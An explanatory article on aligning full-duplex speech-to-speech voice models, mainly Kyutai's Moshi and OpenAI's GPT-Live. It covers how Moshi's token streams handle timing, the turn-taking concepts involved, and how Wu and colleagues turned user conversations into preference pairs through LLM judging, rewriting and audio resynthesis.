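# Aligning speech-to-speech conversational models with user interaction data

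## What is a speech-to-speech model, and what does it mean to align one?

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes in speech and produces speech directly, without separate programs to transcribe the user and read the answer aloud. Some of these models can answer only after the user has finished speaking, while others, called full-duplex models, can listen and speak at the same time. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text and recorded speech, which gives it language, general knowledge and a voice. They then apply post-training, a further stage of training that changes how the model behaves. Aligning the model means using post-training to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. For a voice assistant, this includes when it answers as well as what it says.

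Conversations with real users are an obvious source of data for this stage. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, used them to align Moshi, a full-duplex model from the French research laboratory Kyutai. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for speech-to-speech dialogue at a large scale before.

### Three designs, one exchange

A user says in an unhappy voice, "My phone won't turn on." She stops for half a second and adds, "What should I do?" The assistant begins to explain how to hold down the power button. She says "mhm" while it is talking, and a moment later she interrupts with "wait, I tried that".

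The oldest design, the cascade, handles this with three systems in a row. A speech recogniser turns her words into text, a text language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Each starts only after the previous one finishes, so the delays add up. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, and OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) put its average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The typical gap between turns in human conversation is around 200 milliseconds, according to *Human turn-taking development*, a review of research on how children learn to converse.

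The cascade also drops her tone of voice. *WavChat*, a survey of spoken dialogue models (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), borrows an example from an earlier system in which a user asks what to do about a dead phone. If he sounds cheerful, a good reply might ask which new phone he has in mind; if he sounds sad, it should offer sympathy and turn to the repair. The text model receives only the transcript, which is the same in both cases. Engineers have reduced this loss by giving the text model some information about emotion and style along with the words. The cascade is also much more convenient to align, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because developers can do it entirely in text.

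A turn-based speech-to-speech model replaces the three systems with one network, so the network that composes the answer also receives the tone of the question. OpenAI reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o. But the network still starts work only after a small separate program, the turn detector, signals that the user has finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the assistant cuts the user off if the detector signals too early and feels sluggish if it signals too late.

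Silence does not reliably show that a speaker has finished a turn. For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors and had annotators label it by hand. The median pause within a speaker's turn was 0.51 seconds. When the other speaker took over after a silence, the median silence was 0.38 seconds. Both medians were nearly the same in an older corpus of telephone calls. Pauses within a turn thus tend to be longer than the silences that end one, so no fixed threshold can reliably tell them apart. The unhappy user's half-second pause after "won't turn on" could easily trigger a reply before she had asked anything.

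People can reply quickly because they do not wait for silence. *Breathing for answering* reports that people need 600 to 1,200 milliseconds to start naming a picture, yet gaps in conversation average between 0 and 300 milliseconds, so the listener must have begun planning while the other person was still talking. In the smooth handovers that Jiang and colleagues recorded, the next speaker came in a median of 151 milliseconds before the turn ended. None of the 14 automatic systems they tested could match that without a large number of false alarms.

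A full-duplex model needs no turn detector. It continuously takes in the user's audio and continuously outputs either speech or silence, so it can stay quiet when the user pauses for half a second, keep talking when the user says "mhm", and stop when the user says "wait". The design makes this possible, but the model has to learn it in training. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) describe a model with a theoretical delay of 160 milliseconds and a delay of about 200 in practice. They estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 per cent of spoken time, which a turn-based system misses. The design has since reached a mass-market product, ChatGPT's voice mode (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). Because a full-duplex conversation is a continuous stream of sound, a developer can't mark separate turns as good or bad, as they can with the messages in a text chat.

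### How Moshi works

Moshi handles sound through Mimi, a neural codec in which one network compresses audio into whole numbers and another rebuilds the audio from them. Mimi cuts the audio into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 per second, and describes each frame with 8 numbers, called tokens, one for each level of encoding. Each token is one of 2,048 entries in a codebook and so carries 11 bits, which means a second of speech takes 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits. The first level mostly captures linguistic content, because Kyutai trained it to match the output of WavLM, a network that had learned to represent speech from unlabelled recordings. The other seven carry acoustic detail, such as the sound of the voice and the room. Level 2 encodes the audio directly rather than what level 1 left over, and each of levels 3 to 8 encodes the error that remains after the acoustic levels before it.

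A language model can process speech in this form much as it processes text, by predicting the next token. But at eight tokens per frame, one voice takes 100 tokens a second, while the same speech written as text takes 3 or 4. Kyutai therefore split the work between two networks. The larger, the Temporal Transformer, has 7 billion parameters and started out as Helium, a text model that Kyutai built from scratch. It runs once per frame and condenses everything up to that point into a single vector. The smaller Depth Transformer uses that vector to produce the frame's audio tokens one after another.

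At every frame, Moshi handles 17 tokens in three streams: one text token for its own words, eight tokens for its own audio, and eight for the user's audio. It generates the first two streams, with the text token before the audio tokens, and receives the third from the microphone. The user's words never appear as text in the model. Défossez and colleagues call the text stream the Inner Monologue. When they removed design features one by one, they found that the Inner Monologue was among the most important for speech quality.

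The text stream must contain a token for every frame, but there are fewer words than frames, so padding tokens fill the gaps. A special end-of-padding token goes in the last frame before a word begins, and ordinary padding tokens go in the other frames without words. In English conversation, about 65 per cent of the text stream is padding.

The table shows twelve frames, or 0.96 seconds, of an invented stretch of the phone conversation, starting as the user reaches the last word of "What should I do?"

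| Frame | Starts at | User's audio (read) | Moshi's text (written) | Moshi's audio (written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | "do" | padding | near-silence |
| 2 | 80 ms | "do" | padding | near-silence |
| 3 | 160 ms | "do" | padding | near-silence |
| 4 | 240 ms | quiet | padding | near-silence |
| 5 | 320 ms | quiet | end of padding | near-silence |
| 6 | 400 ms | quiet | "Try" | "try" |
| 7 | 480 ms | quiet | padding | "try" |
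| 8 | 560 ms | quiet | end of padding | "try" |
| 9 | 640 ms | "mhm" | "hold" | "holding" |
| 10 | 720 ms | "mhm" | "ing" | "holding" |
| 11 | 800 ms | "mhm" | end of padding | "holding" |
| 12 | 880 ms | quiet | "the" | "the" |

In the first five frames Moshi keeps generating audio tokens, which decode into a nearly silent waveform. At frame 5 it generates the end-of-padding token, which commits it to starting a word but doesn't yet determine which one. Défossez and colleagues found that splitting the choice into these two steps helped the model. From frame 9 to frame 11 both sides are speaking, which requires no special handling because each voice has its own eight tokens in every frame. The user's "mhm" becomes part of the context for the model's next token. If the user had said "wait" instead, a well-behaved model would soon have returned to padding.

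The table doesn't show that the seven acoustic tokens of each frame come one frame after its linguistic token. This delay made the generated speech more stable. Collecting a frame takes 80 milliseconds and the delay adds another 80, which accounts for the theoretical figure of 160 milliseconds.

Timing in Moshi therefore depends largely on which token the model writes next in the text stream. Forcing an end-of-padding token makes it start talking immediately. A model will talk over people if it writes this token too readily, or keep them waiting if it writes it too rarely. Padding is so common that Kyutai halved its weight in the training objective during Moshi's first training stage on audio.

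### Pauses, gaps, backchannels and interruptions

Tests of voice models use terms from the study of conversation. A turn is the stretch during which one person holds the floor. A pause is a silence inside a turn, such as the half second before "What should I do?" in the phone exchange, and the assistant should stay quiet through it. A gap is the silence between one speaker's turn and the next, and it is negative when the second speaker starts early. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* cites a result that listeners do not perceive a gap or an overlap of less than 120 milliseconds as one. For a French version of a widely used test, *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) defines smooth turn-taking as responding after the user has finished, without undue delay.

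A backchannel is a short signal from the listener, such as "mhm", that does not claim the turn. *Easy Turn* (2025) gives "uh-huh" and "right" as other examples. When the user backchannels, the assistant should keep talking. When the user is telling a long story, the assistant may backchannel too, as long as it does not then take over.

When a user interrupts with something like "wait, I tried that", they are claiming the turn, and the assistant should stop and respond to what they just said. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) therefore measures how often the model addresses the new utterance, how often it continues its old answer, and how long it takes to stop speaking. Assistants can also interrupt users. This is usually a fault, though Ji and colleagues allow for cases where the assistant interrupts to clarify what the user means.

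The beginning of an utterance often does not reveal which kind it is. Jiang and colleagues labeled failed interruptions separately and excluded them from the scoring, because at the first sound they are indistinguishable from successful ones. In these recordings, interrupted speakers kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds. The mix of utterances also varied with the type of conversation, from 5.2 backchannels and 2.1 interruptions a minute in casual conversations to 3.1 and 2.5 in structured arguments. An assistant would keep breaking off for no reason if it stopped at every sound from the user, but would talk through real objections if it ignored them all.

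### Learning from preferences

Before any alignment, Moshi learned to converse by imitation. Kyutai trained it on 7 million hours of audio, most of it English speech, and then on 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each caller on a separate channel, which gave it examples of real people talking over each other. The final stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. A language model wrote scripts for Moshi and a user, and a speech synthesiser voiced both parts. None of this data includes a real person talking to Moshi. Imitation is also limited because each example shows one acceptable continuation but not which others would be bad.

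Preference learning makes the comparison using preference pairs. Each pair contains one conversation up to a certain point, with a preferred and a rejected continuation. In the dead phone example, the rejected reply in a pair about content might repeat the power-button advice after "I tried that", while the preferred reply asks about the charger. In a pair about timing, both replies can have the same words, but the rejected one begins during the half-second pause and the preferred one begins after "What should I do?"

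In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements as a score. The main model then produces new outputs and is trained to favour those that score well. Wu and colleagues consider this expensive and often unstable even for text. It is worse for speech, because throughout training someone must listen to the outputs or a speech recogniser must transcribe them. Wu and colleagues instead chose methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no reward model and trains the main model directly on the compared pairs.

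They also trained the model offline, on a fixed set of pairs they had made beforehand. In online training, the model produces new outputs as it learns, and these are scored. Offline training is simpler, and developers can inspect the data before using it. But the pairs contain mistakes made by the model that took part in the conversations, and the model being trained moves away from those mistakes and may start making others. Wu and colleagues suggest online training as a way to keep improving the model as new conversations arrive.

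Both approaches need many judgments, and human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. AI feedback replaces them with judgments from an LLM judge, a text language model that scores or compares responses according to written instructions. Wu and colleagues used such a judge, citing 2024 work by Lee and colleagues in which AI feedback gave results comparable to human feedback on text tasks. For a spoken conversation, a text judge receives only a transcript, plus the timing of each word if the developer supplies it. The user's tone of voice, which a speech-to-speech model can take into account, is therefore missing again when the judge evaluates the replies.

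### Helpful, engaging and safe

Wu and colleagues aim for a "more helpful, engaging and safe experience", and each of these words has its own meaning in speech. A helpful spoken answer is correct, follows the user's instructions and is suited to listening. Défossez and colleagues had found ordinary chatbot training data unsuitable for Moshi partly because it makes little sense to read a web address or a long bulleted list aloud. The model also has to reply, and at the right time. In the alignment work, an LLM judge scored Moshi's replies on seven axes, two of which, talking over the user and failing to answer, concern how the model takes part in the conversation rather than what it says. The other five were helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, adherence to instructions, and tone, which here meant faults such as a defensive manner that leads to frequent refusals.

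A model can fail at safety by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones that only sound alarming. The safety tests that Wu and colleagues chose cover both failures. OpenAI, which has a voice product in daily use, defines safety more broadly. It tests its voice models on violence, sexual content, self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, which is unhealthy dependence on or attachment to an AI system. It also limits the models to a set of predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person.

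Engagement is the vaguest of the three. In the Moshi work, it meant that the model takes an active part in the conversation and keeps it interesting, not that users stay longer or return more often, as companies that run apps usually mean. Engagement was not one of the judge's seven axes, and the training pairs came from replies that had scored badly on content, manner or timing. It was rated only after training, when annotators used transcripts to judge the finished model's engagement, coherence and relevance.

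## Why do voice models need alignment of their own?

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, on 8 July 2026, it said that over 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Voice is a spoken conversation, while Dictation only turns speech into a typed message, so the count includes people who dictate a question and read the answer. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, gives a newer figure of 250 million weekly users, which also combines the two. Fry announced that number on 2 November, without independent verification, according to iProfesional's *OpenAI revela que ChatGPT maneja 20% de búsquedas de Google*. The number of people who hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT must be smaller than either total, but GPT-Live is the default voice model for both free and paying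 users.

It has also spread beyond ChatGPT. On 10 September OpenAI opened the model to outside developers at five cents a minute, with support for telephone calls, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Yelp uses it to answer calls about restaurant reservations and food orders, so some people who talk to it may never have used ChatGPT. An updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and developers on 20 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). Other companies have built similar systems. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* lists Nvidia's PersonaPlex, which is based on Moshi and free to download, and a model from Thinking Machines Lab that pairs a conversational front end with a reasoning model in the background. Google's Gemini Live also offers continuous conversation,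 but it may not be full-duplex.

Misunderstanding a spoken request can now have larger consequences too, because the model may act on the mistake as well as give a poor answer. In the desktop version, a user can start several tasks from one conversation and keep talking while software agents carry them out. Fortune (2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a work trip, in which ChatGPT checks the calendar for conflicts, searches the inbox for flight changes and prepares meeting notes. OpenAI's voice product lead, Atty Eleti, expects voice to become "kind of the primary interface to computing" (Axios, *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, 2026).

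### What GPT-Live delegates

In GPT-Live, a voice model runs the conversation and passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a text model. Many times a second, the voice model's output determines whether it speaks, listens, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. After it passes on a question, it keeps talking until the result arrives. The text model was GPT-5.5 at launch. In the developer version, the developer can choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. The two models share the context of the conversation but run separately. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server shortens the wait by giving the text model that context when the call starts, before any work is delegated.

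Delegation makes a large difference to what a voice assistant can answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports results from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its turn-based predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, scored 45.3 per cent. On BrowseComp, which tests searches for hard-to-find facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2 per cent and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7 per cent.

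A voice system gets some of its alignment from the text model it delegates to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. If a caller asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and GPT-Live delegates the question to GPT-5.5, the accuracy of the result, its caution and any refusal depend largely on how OpenAI aligned GPT-5.5 in text. If a developer has connected another company's model, these qualities depend largely on how that company aligned it.

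But the text model's training cannot help with a question that never reaches it. The voice model has to recognise when to delegate, fill the wait without guessing at the answer, turn the result into speech, and stop if the caller interrupts. It alone handles small talk and callers who start to sound upset. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-Live separate safety training. Testers tried the model before that training, and their findings led OpenAI to focus on areas such as sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. All of these can come up in casual conversation, where there may be no research or reasoning to delegate.

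Even when a voice model delegates a request to another system, the answer needs some adjustment before it is spoken. For example, OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to Codex, its coding agent, includes the instruction "Reply in two short spoken sentences."

### An answer for the screen and an answer for the ear

A text assistant might respond to the user whose phone won't turn on like this:

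If your phone won't turn on, you can first charge it for at least 30 minutes with a different cable and adapter. If that doesn't work, you can force a restart by holding *Power* and *Volume down* together for 10–15 seconds, then check the charging port for dust, moisture or damage. If it still won't turn on, the battery or display may have failed, and you can book a repair through the link below.

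This answer works well on a screen, where the user can try the first step, look back for the second and skip what she has already done. Read aloud, it takes about 25 seconds, and she has to remember which buttons to press while the voice moves on to the charging port. The bold type and numbering no longer help her, and there is no link below. A better spoken answer would be "Plug it in for half an hour, with a different cable if you have one. Does anything show up on the screen?" This gives her one thing to do and lets her reply, and the model can give the other steps when she needs them.

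The spoken answer is also less complete, so a judge used to written answers might well prefer the list. This is a problem when reusing existing alignment data. Wu and colleagues point out that preference datasets often suit writing, with long responses, bullet points, code and formatting that can't be spoken. A voice model trained on them would learn to prefer answers that don't suit speech. ChatGPT can now show cards for things like weather and sports scores during a voice conversation, so less has to be spoken, but a caller on an ordinary telephone has no screen.

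### Training a Japanese model to write for listeners

*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training could correct this. Written and spoken Japanese differ more than written and spoken English in some respects. Natural spoken Japanese calls for polite verb forms, simpler sentences, and particles at the end of a sentence that signal the speaker's intent. Correct written Japanese can sound robotic or even socially inappropriate when a synthesiser reads it out.

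Their model is a SpeechLLM, which takes in speech but produces text for a separate synthesiser to read aloud. It therefore sits between a cascade and a speech-to-speech model. A speech encoder feeds a small connecting network, which feeds Sarashina-7B, a Japanese text model. The researchers first trained only the connecting network, so that the text model could use speech. After this training, the SpeechLLM answered spoken questions much as a text chatbot would, with answers averaging 326 words.

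The researchers took the preference data from three existing collections, translated it into Japanese, and voiced the users' side with a synthesiser. For SpeechPref, annotators had listened to synthesised answers and chosen the ones they preferred. The other two, InstructS2S-200K and DeepDialog, supplied instructions and everyday chat. For these, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and a large text model, gpt-oss-120B, scored how suitable each was for speech. For the instructions, the researchers kept a prompt only if its best answer scored at least 90 out of 100. They then paired that answer only with rejected answers that scored less than two-thirds as high, which excluded pairs with similar scores.

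Training combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which is plain imitation of the preferred answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The DPO term makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while holding the model close to its starting point. The second term only makes the preferred answer more likely. Zhao and colleagues tried values of *w* from 0.5 to 0.99, and spoken answers generally improved as DPO received more weight. They conclude that the model learned more from the contrast between written and spoken style than from imitation. With the everyday chat data, heavy imitation made the model worse at following instructions.

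They built two tests from ELYZA-tasks-100, a Japanese test of instruction following, after removing tasks that make little sense aloud, such as manipulating strings of text or writing essays. The 36 remaining tasks, with their original written answers as references, form the Elyza test. For SpokenElyza, gpt-oss-120B rewrote the reference answers for listening, and a native Japanese speaker listened to them and corrected them where necessary. Two answers were still too long, which left 34 tasks. Another text model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, graded the tested models' answers from 1 to 5. On SpokenElyza, an accurate answer in written style earns a 3, one in natural spoken Japanese a 4, and one that is especially easy to follow by ear a 5.

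The researchers tested the model before and after preference training, with and without a prompt that told it to answer in a conversational style.

| Model | Elyza score | SpokenElyza score | Words per answer | Characters that cannot be spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.97 | 2.91 | 326 | 13.46% |
| Before, with spoken-style prompt | not reported | 2.94 | 66 | 3.69% |
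| After preference training | 3.78 | 2.97 | 302 | 12.65% |
| After, with spoken-style prompt | not reported | 3.44 | 78 | 3.24% |

Preference training alone hardly changed the answers. The prompt alone cut their length by four-fifths but barely raised the score either. Only the two together produced a clear gain, of 18 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt alone may cut answers too short, and that training helps the model give complete answers that still sound like speech.

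The evidence for this is thin. A gain of 0.53 on 34 questions is 18 points in total, all assigned by a single automatic judge. People listened to the reference answers, but the model's own answers were graded from text, and no listener rated how they sounded. gpt-oss-120B was also used in both training, where it chose many of the preferred answers, and testing, where it wrote the spoken references.

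Along with the improvement, the model's score on Elyza fell by about 5 per cent. It fell by 9 per cent when the researchers updated the text model's top four layers instead of selected parameters in every layer, mainly those that control attention. They say that a decrease was to be expected, partly because SpeechLLMs are weaker than cascades, but that cannot explain a difference between two versions of the same SpeechLLM. Their other explanation, that Elyza was designed for written answers and may penalise conversational ones, is more plausible. If so, the model lost marks for style rather than ability, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone. There is also no Elyza score for the trained model with the prompt, so the decrease for that version, which spoke best, is unknown.

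### Timing, turns and transcripts

The Japanese study deals only with wording. Each test consists of one question and one finished answer, and it makes no difference when the answer begins. In a live conversation, the same words can come too early or too late.

How long a voice model should wait before replying depends on who is speaking. Speak, which offers a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think and interrupted them almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI published this result in a product announcement without describing the test, so it is weak evidence of how much better the model is. It does show why one fixed delay is a poor solution. A learner searching for a word may need several seconds, but a wait that long would feel like a fault to someone asking for the time.

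Wu and colleagues note that text preference data usually covers one or a few turns. A spoken conversation, however, has many short turns, which can overlap. It can also be long. Eleti told reporters that he had held conversations of 30 to 40 minutes with ChatGPT while out walking (Quartz, 2026). Over half an hour, an assistant can annoy a user with habits that nobody would notice in a single reply, such as saying "got it" after every sentence.

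Separating such a conversation into turns takes some guesswork. GPT-Live can talk without turns, but the ChatGPT display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still need them. Uberti and Malkani describe how a server infers the turns from partial transcripts and timing. The latest message stays provisional, and its text, timing and even speaker can change as more audio arrives. An "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking should not necessarily count as a message, but a longer remark often should. Finalizing a message too early fragments the record, while waiting too long delays every feature that needs the transcript. Anyone who later uses such a record for alignment is judging one reconstruction of the conversation, and an interruption may look like an ordinary answer if the boundary between turns is placed differently.

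The transcript may also contain the wrong words. Mishearing a letter or number can change the meaning of a whole request, and OpenAI claimed reliable recognition of both as one of the main improvements in GPT-Live-1.1, according to 凤凰网. If a user says "fifty" and the recogniser writes "fifteen", a judge reading the transcript will reject a correct answer, and preference training will then teach the model to avoid that answer.

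People could check the audio instead, but listening to a 30-minute conversation takes 30 minutes. Transcription is faster, but it leaves out the speaker's tone. OpenAI relies on transcription in new safety tests that start from recordings that users agreed to share.

### The case for aligning in text

A developer can avoid many of these problems by building a cascade, in which a text model writes every reply. The developer can align that model with ordinary text data and replace it whenever a better one appears. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that combine a SpeechLLM with a separate synthesiser as the dominant approach to spoken interaction. They add that models which generate speech directly often lose abilities during speech training and do worse than cascades on tests such as VoiceBench. Their results also show that a text instruction can make answers considerably shorter, although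 it did little for the overall score.

A cascade can also be full-duplex rather than turn-based. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) tests full-duplex systems, including Freeze-Omni, which surrounds a text model with components that process speech as it arrives. Its developers froze the text model's parameters during speech training. This protects what the model learned from text alignment, but its input now comes from a speech encoder, and it may not respond to that exactly as it would to typed words.

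The usual drawbacks of a cascade are delay and the loss of the user's tone of voice, and better engineering can reduce both. Making text alignment cover timing is harder. Freeze-Omni relies on a voice activity detector, which registers whether someone is speaking but does not distinguish "mhm" from "wait". The developer can add another component to tell them apart, but must train it on examples of spoken conversation, which the text model's preference data does not contain.

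## How are conversations with users turned into training data?

Kyutai collected spoken conversations by letting people talk to Moshi. Wu and colleagues gave a large number of users access to a version that could already hold a conversation. Their only instruction was not to share personal or sensitive information. The researchers suggested no topics, to avoid biasing the data towards particular subjects or behaviours. Some users asked for information or instructions, and others just chatted. Users interrupted Moshi, talked over it and left long pauses, and Moshi made the mistakes it makes in ordinary use.

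A preference pair consists of a bad reply and a better one, but a recording of a user's conversation with Moshi doesn't identify the bad replies or include better ones. Wu and colleagues used Mistral Large 2, a text model from Mistral AI, to score Moshi's replies and rewrite the bad ones. They then had to turn the text back into audio before Moshi could learn from it.

### From recording to transcript

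The researchers transcribed the user's speech with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and a tool that records when each word starts and ends. They then deleted the user's audio for privacy. They kept Moshi's audio and made a timestamped transcript of it too.

The timestamps matter because people and models talk at the same time. In one conversation that Wu and colleagues published, the user keeps saying "oh my god" while Moshi moves on to its next joke. When both speakers' words are merged in time order, part of the transcript reads "why my god don't scientists trust atoms". To make such material usable for a text model, the researchers divided the transcripts into segments, each with a speaker, a start and an end. They also removed examples in which the recogniser had repeatedly failed, for instance by writing meaningless letters over and over. A wrong word that makes sense can still stay in.

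### Scoring the replies

Mistral Large 2 scored Moshi's replies on the seven axes, from helpfulness to failing to answer, with a separate prompt for each. For every reply, the judge had to write a short evaluation, give a score from 0 to 4 and state whether the reply was problematic. It gave −1 if the axis did not apply, as with factual accuracy for a "hello". Wu and colleagues flagged replies that scored badly on one or more axes.

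They adapted some of the axes for a judge that receives only text. For adherence to instructions, they left out requests to whisper or change tone of voice, because a transcript cannot show how a reply sounded. Their main description of the tone axis mentions defensiveness and frequent refusals, but they told the judge to look for replies that were lively and engaging rather than lazy or tired, so engagement still affected the scores through tone.

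One low score was enough to make a reply a bad example, even if the reply was safe. If Moshi refused a harmless request, the judge might give the refusal full marks for safety but low marks for helpfulness. The rewriting step then determined how cautious the preferred reply should be.

Text models do not always judge timing correctly from timestamps, so Wu and colleagues also used a program to detect interruptions and missing answers. If the user's sentence ends at 44.57 seconds and Moshi starts its reply at 43.09, the two overlap by 1.48 seconds. A program can calculate this correctly every time, even across more than a hundred thousand conversations.

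But timing alone doesn't show whether something went wrong. In another published conversation, a user who has just said she is nervous says "Well," and then pauses for 2.9 seconds before continuing. A rule that treated every long silence as a failure to answer would count this pause too, although she clearly had more to say and Moshi was right to wait. A rule against all overlap would also flag normal conversation, since people often start speaking slightly before the other person has finished. The faults identified in the data therefore depend partly on how much silence and overlap the program allows.

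### Writing a better reply

For each flagged reply with a content problem, Wu and colleagues gave Mistral Large 2 the conversation up to the user's last words, Moshi's reply and the problems the judge had found. They instructed it to change the reply as little as possible if it could be repaired, and to write a new one if the original was much worse than a new answer would be. The model also had to explain the change and rate the improvement from 0 to 3.

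To correct timing problems when Moshi had interrupted with a suitable reply, the researchers kept the words and moved them to after the end of the user's sentence. If the words were also unsuitable, Mistral Large 2 revised or replaced them. When Moshi had failed to answer, the researchers used the long silence as the rejected continuation, and Mistral Large 2 wrote the answer that should have followed.

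The table shows one pair of each kind. The factual error is an example from the rewriting prompt, but the times and the question are invented. The interruption comes from the conversation with the nervous user, who is planning a trip to Australia, and only the later start is invented. Wu and colleagues recorded that conversation after aligning Moshi, so it was not in the training data, but it contains the fault that the timing pairs target.

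| | Factual error | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| User's last words | "How many ounces are in a pound?" (3.10–4.60 s) | "I don't know anything about the country." (42.53–44.57 s) |
| Rejected continuation | "There are 17 ounces in a pound." (4.90–6.70 s) | "That's alright, we can explore together." (43.09–44.97 s) |
| Preferred continuation | "There are 16 ounces in a pound." (4.90–6.70 s) | The same words (44.80–46.68 s) |

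In the first pair, only the number changes. If Mistral Large 2 had written a new answer, the replies would also have differed in length and style, and Moshi could have learned to prefer a certain length or style instead of the correct fact. In the second pair, the words stay the same and only the timing changes. Moshi originally began speaking 0.56 seconds into the user's sentence, when she had said little more than "I don't know". In the preferred version, it begins 0.23 seconds after she finishes.

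### Rebuilding the audio

Moshi takes in the user's speech as audio, so it could not train on these pairs until the user's words were turned back into audio. Wu and colleagues synthesised the speech from the transcript, placing each word at the time the user had originally said it.

The synthesiser uses the same time-aligned text as Moshi. Kyutai (2024) explains that delaying the audio tokens by a few seconds turns this kind of model into a text-to-speech system, because the text then arrives before the audio. Moving a word to a later frame of the text stream therefore makes the synthesiser say it later. In a resynthesised version of the Australia conversation, a new voice would say "Well," and then pause for the same 2.9 seconds.

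Moshi's original recordings remained in the data, and the researchers synthesised Moshi's voice only for newly written replies. The description of the method makes this clear, although a diagram in the paper shows both sides as synthetic. The user's stream is silent while a new reply plays, so no user says "mhm" or interrupts during these replies. This is a reasonable choice, because nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a reply she never heard.

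Wu and colleagues acknowledge that resynthesis loses the speaker's identity and subtle features of intonation. It also replaces the sound of the users' varied microphones and rooms. In the dead phone example, resynthesis would keep the words "My phone won't turn on" and the half-second pause but lose the unhappy tone of voice. Moshi therefore can't learn from these pairs to answer a sad user differently from a cheerful one who says the same words.

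Resynthesis reduces the harm from transcription errors. If the recogniser has turned "fifty" into "fifteen", the resynthesised audio also contains "fifteen", so a preferred reply about fifteen fits what Moshi receives. The pair no longer matches the original conversation, but it is still a usable example. However, Moshi isn't trained on the unclear speech that caused the error.

### How many pairs, and of what kind

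A conversation could contain several flagged replies. Wu and colleagues used the first and sampled at most one more, which gave them 283,740 pairs. With at most two pairs per conversation, these must come from at least 141,870 conversations. Many pairs have overlapping contexts, because the context for the later reply includes everything that led up to the first. The researchers set aside 13,953 pairs for validation.

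They also made a smaller set of 154,301 pairs with unique contexts. About 57 per cent of these had only a timing problem, 20 per cent had only a content problem and 23 per cent had both. In 82 per cent of the pairs with only a timing problem, Moshi had not answered in time, and in the other 18 per cent it had cut the user off.

The final training data contained 93,490 pairs in very different proportions. The table's numbers for this mix are approximate because they were calculated from rounded percentages.

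| Problem with the rejected reply | Unique contexts | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| No timely answer, no content problem | 72,223 (47%) | about 9,100 (10%) |
| User cut off, no content problem | 16,177 (10%) | about 16,200 (17%) |
| Content problem, with or without a timing problem | 65,901 (43%) | about 68,200 (73%) |

Wu and colleagues removed many of the silence cases because a model can do well on them simply by talking more. In each of these pairs, the preferred continuation is speech and the rejected one is silence. When they trained Moshi on these pairs alone, its replay length, the number of words it produces before it reaches 20 padding tokens, rose from 20.8 to 88.5. The interruption pairs instead reward Moshi for staying quiet until the user has finished. The ratio changed from more than four silence cases per interruption in the unique contexts to nearly two interruptions per silence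 case in the final mix.

The final proportions therefore no longer reflect how often Moshi made each mistake with real users. Not answering was by far its most common timing mistake, but correcting it in proportion to how often it occurred would have produced a model that talks too much. The researchers had to decide for themselves how talkative Moshi should be, because they could not determine this from the users' conversations.

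### Whose preferences the pairs contain

Conversations with users supplied the situations and Moshi's mistakes, but users never chose between two replies. A user may have been happy with a reply that the judge marked down. Wu and colleagues note that the recordings contain many signals from users' reactions to Moshi, but they instructed the judge to assess each reply based only on what came before it.

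The preferences thus come from Mistral Large 2 and the instructions that the researchers gave it. They told it to write replies that were "short, natural, conversational and very informal, a bit funny and cheerful", and to imitate Moshi's manner of speaking in the conversation. Short, informal replies suit speech, but cheerfulness is riskier. It may be pleasant in small talk, but a user worried about a medical result may want a plain answer. The instructions also required each reply to be appropriate in context, so Mistral Large 2 could be more serious when the words made that appropriate, but not when only the user's voice revealed the worry.

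Other instructions limited what Moshi could do. Preferred replies had to be in English even if the user asked for another language or a translation. Moshi was not allowed to claim that it spoke any other language, though it could say that it was learning French. It was also not allowed to give today's date, because it has no clock or internet connection. These rules may well make Moshi more honest about its abilities, but its developers chose them, and they can conflict with what a user wants, such as a sentence in Spanish.

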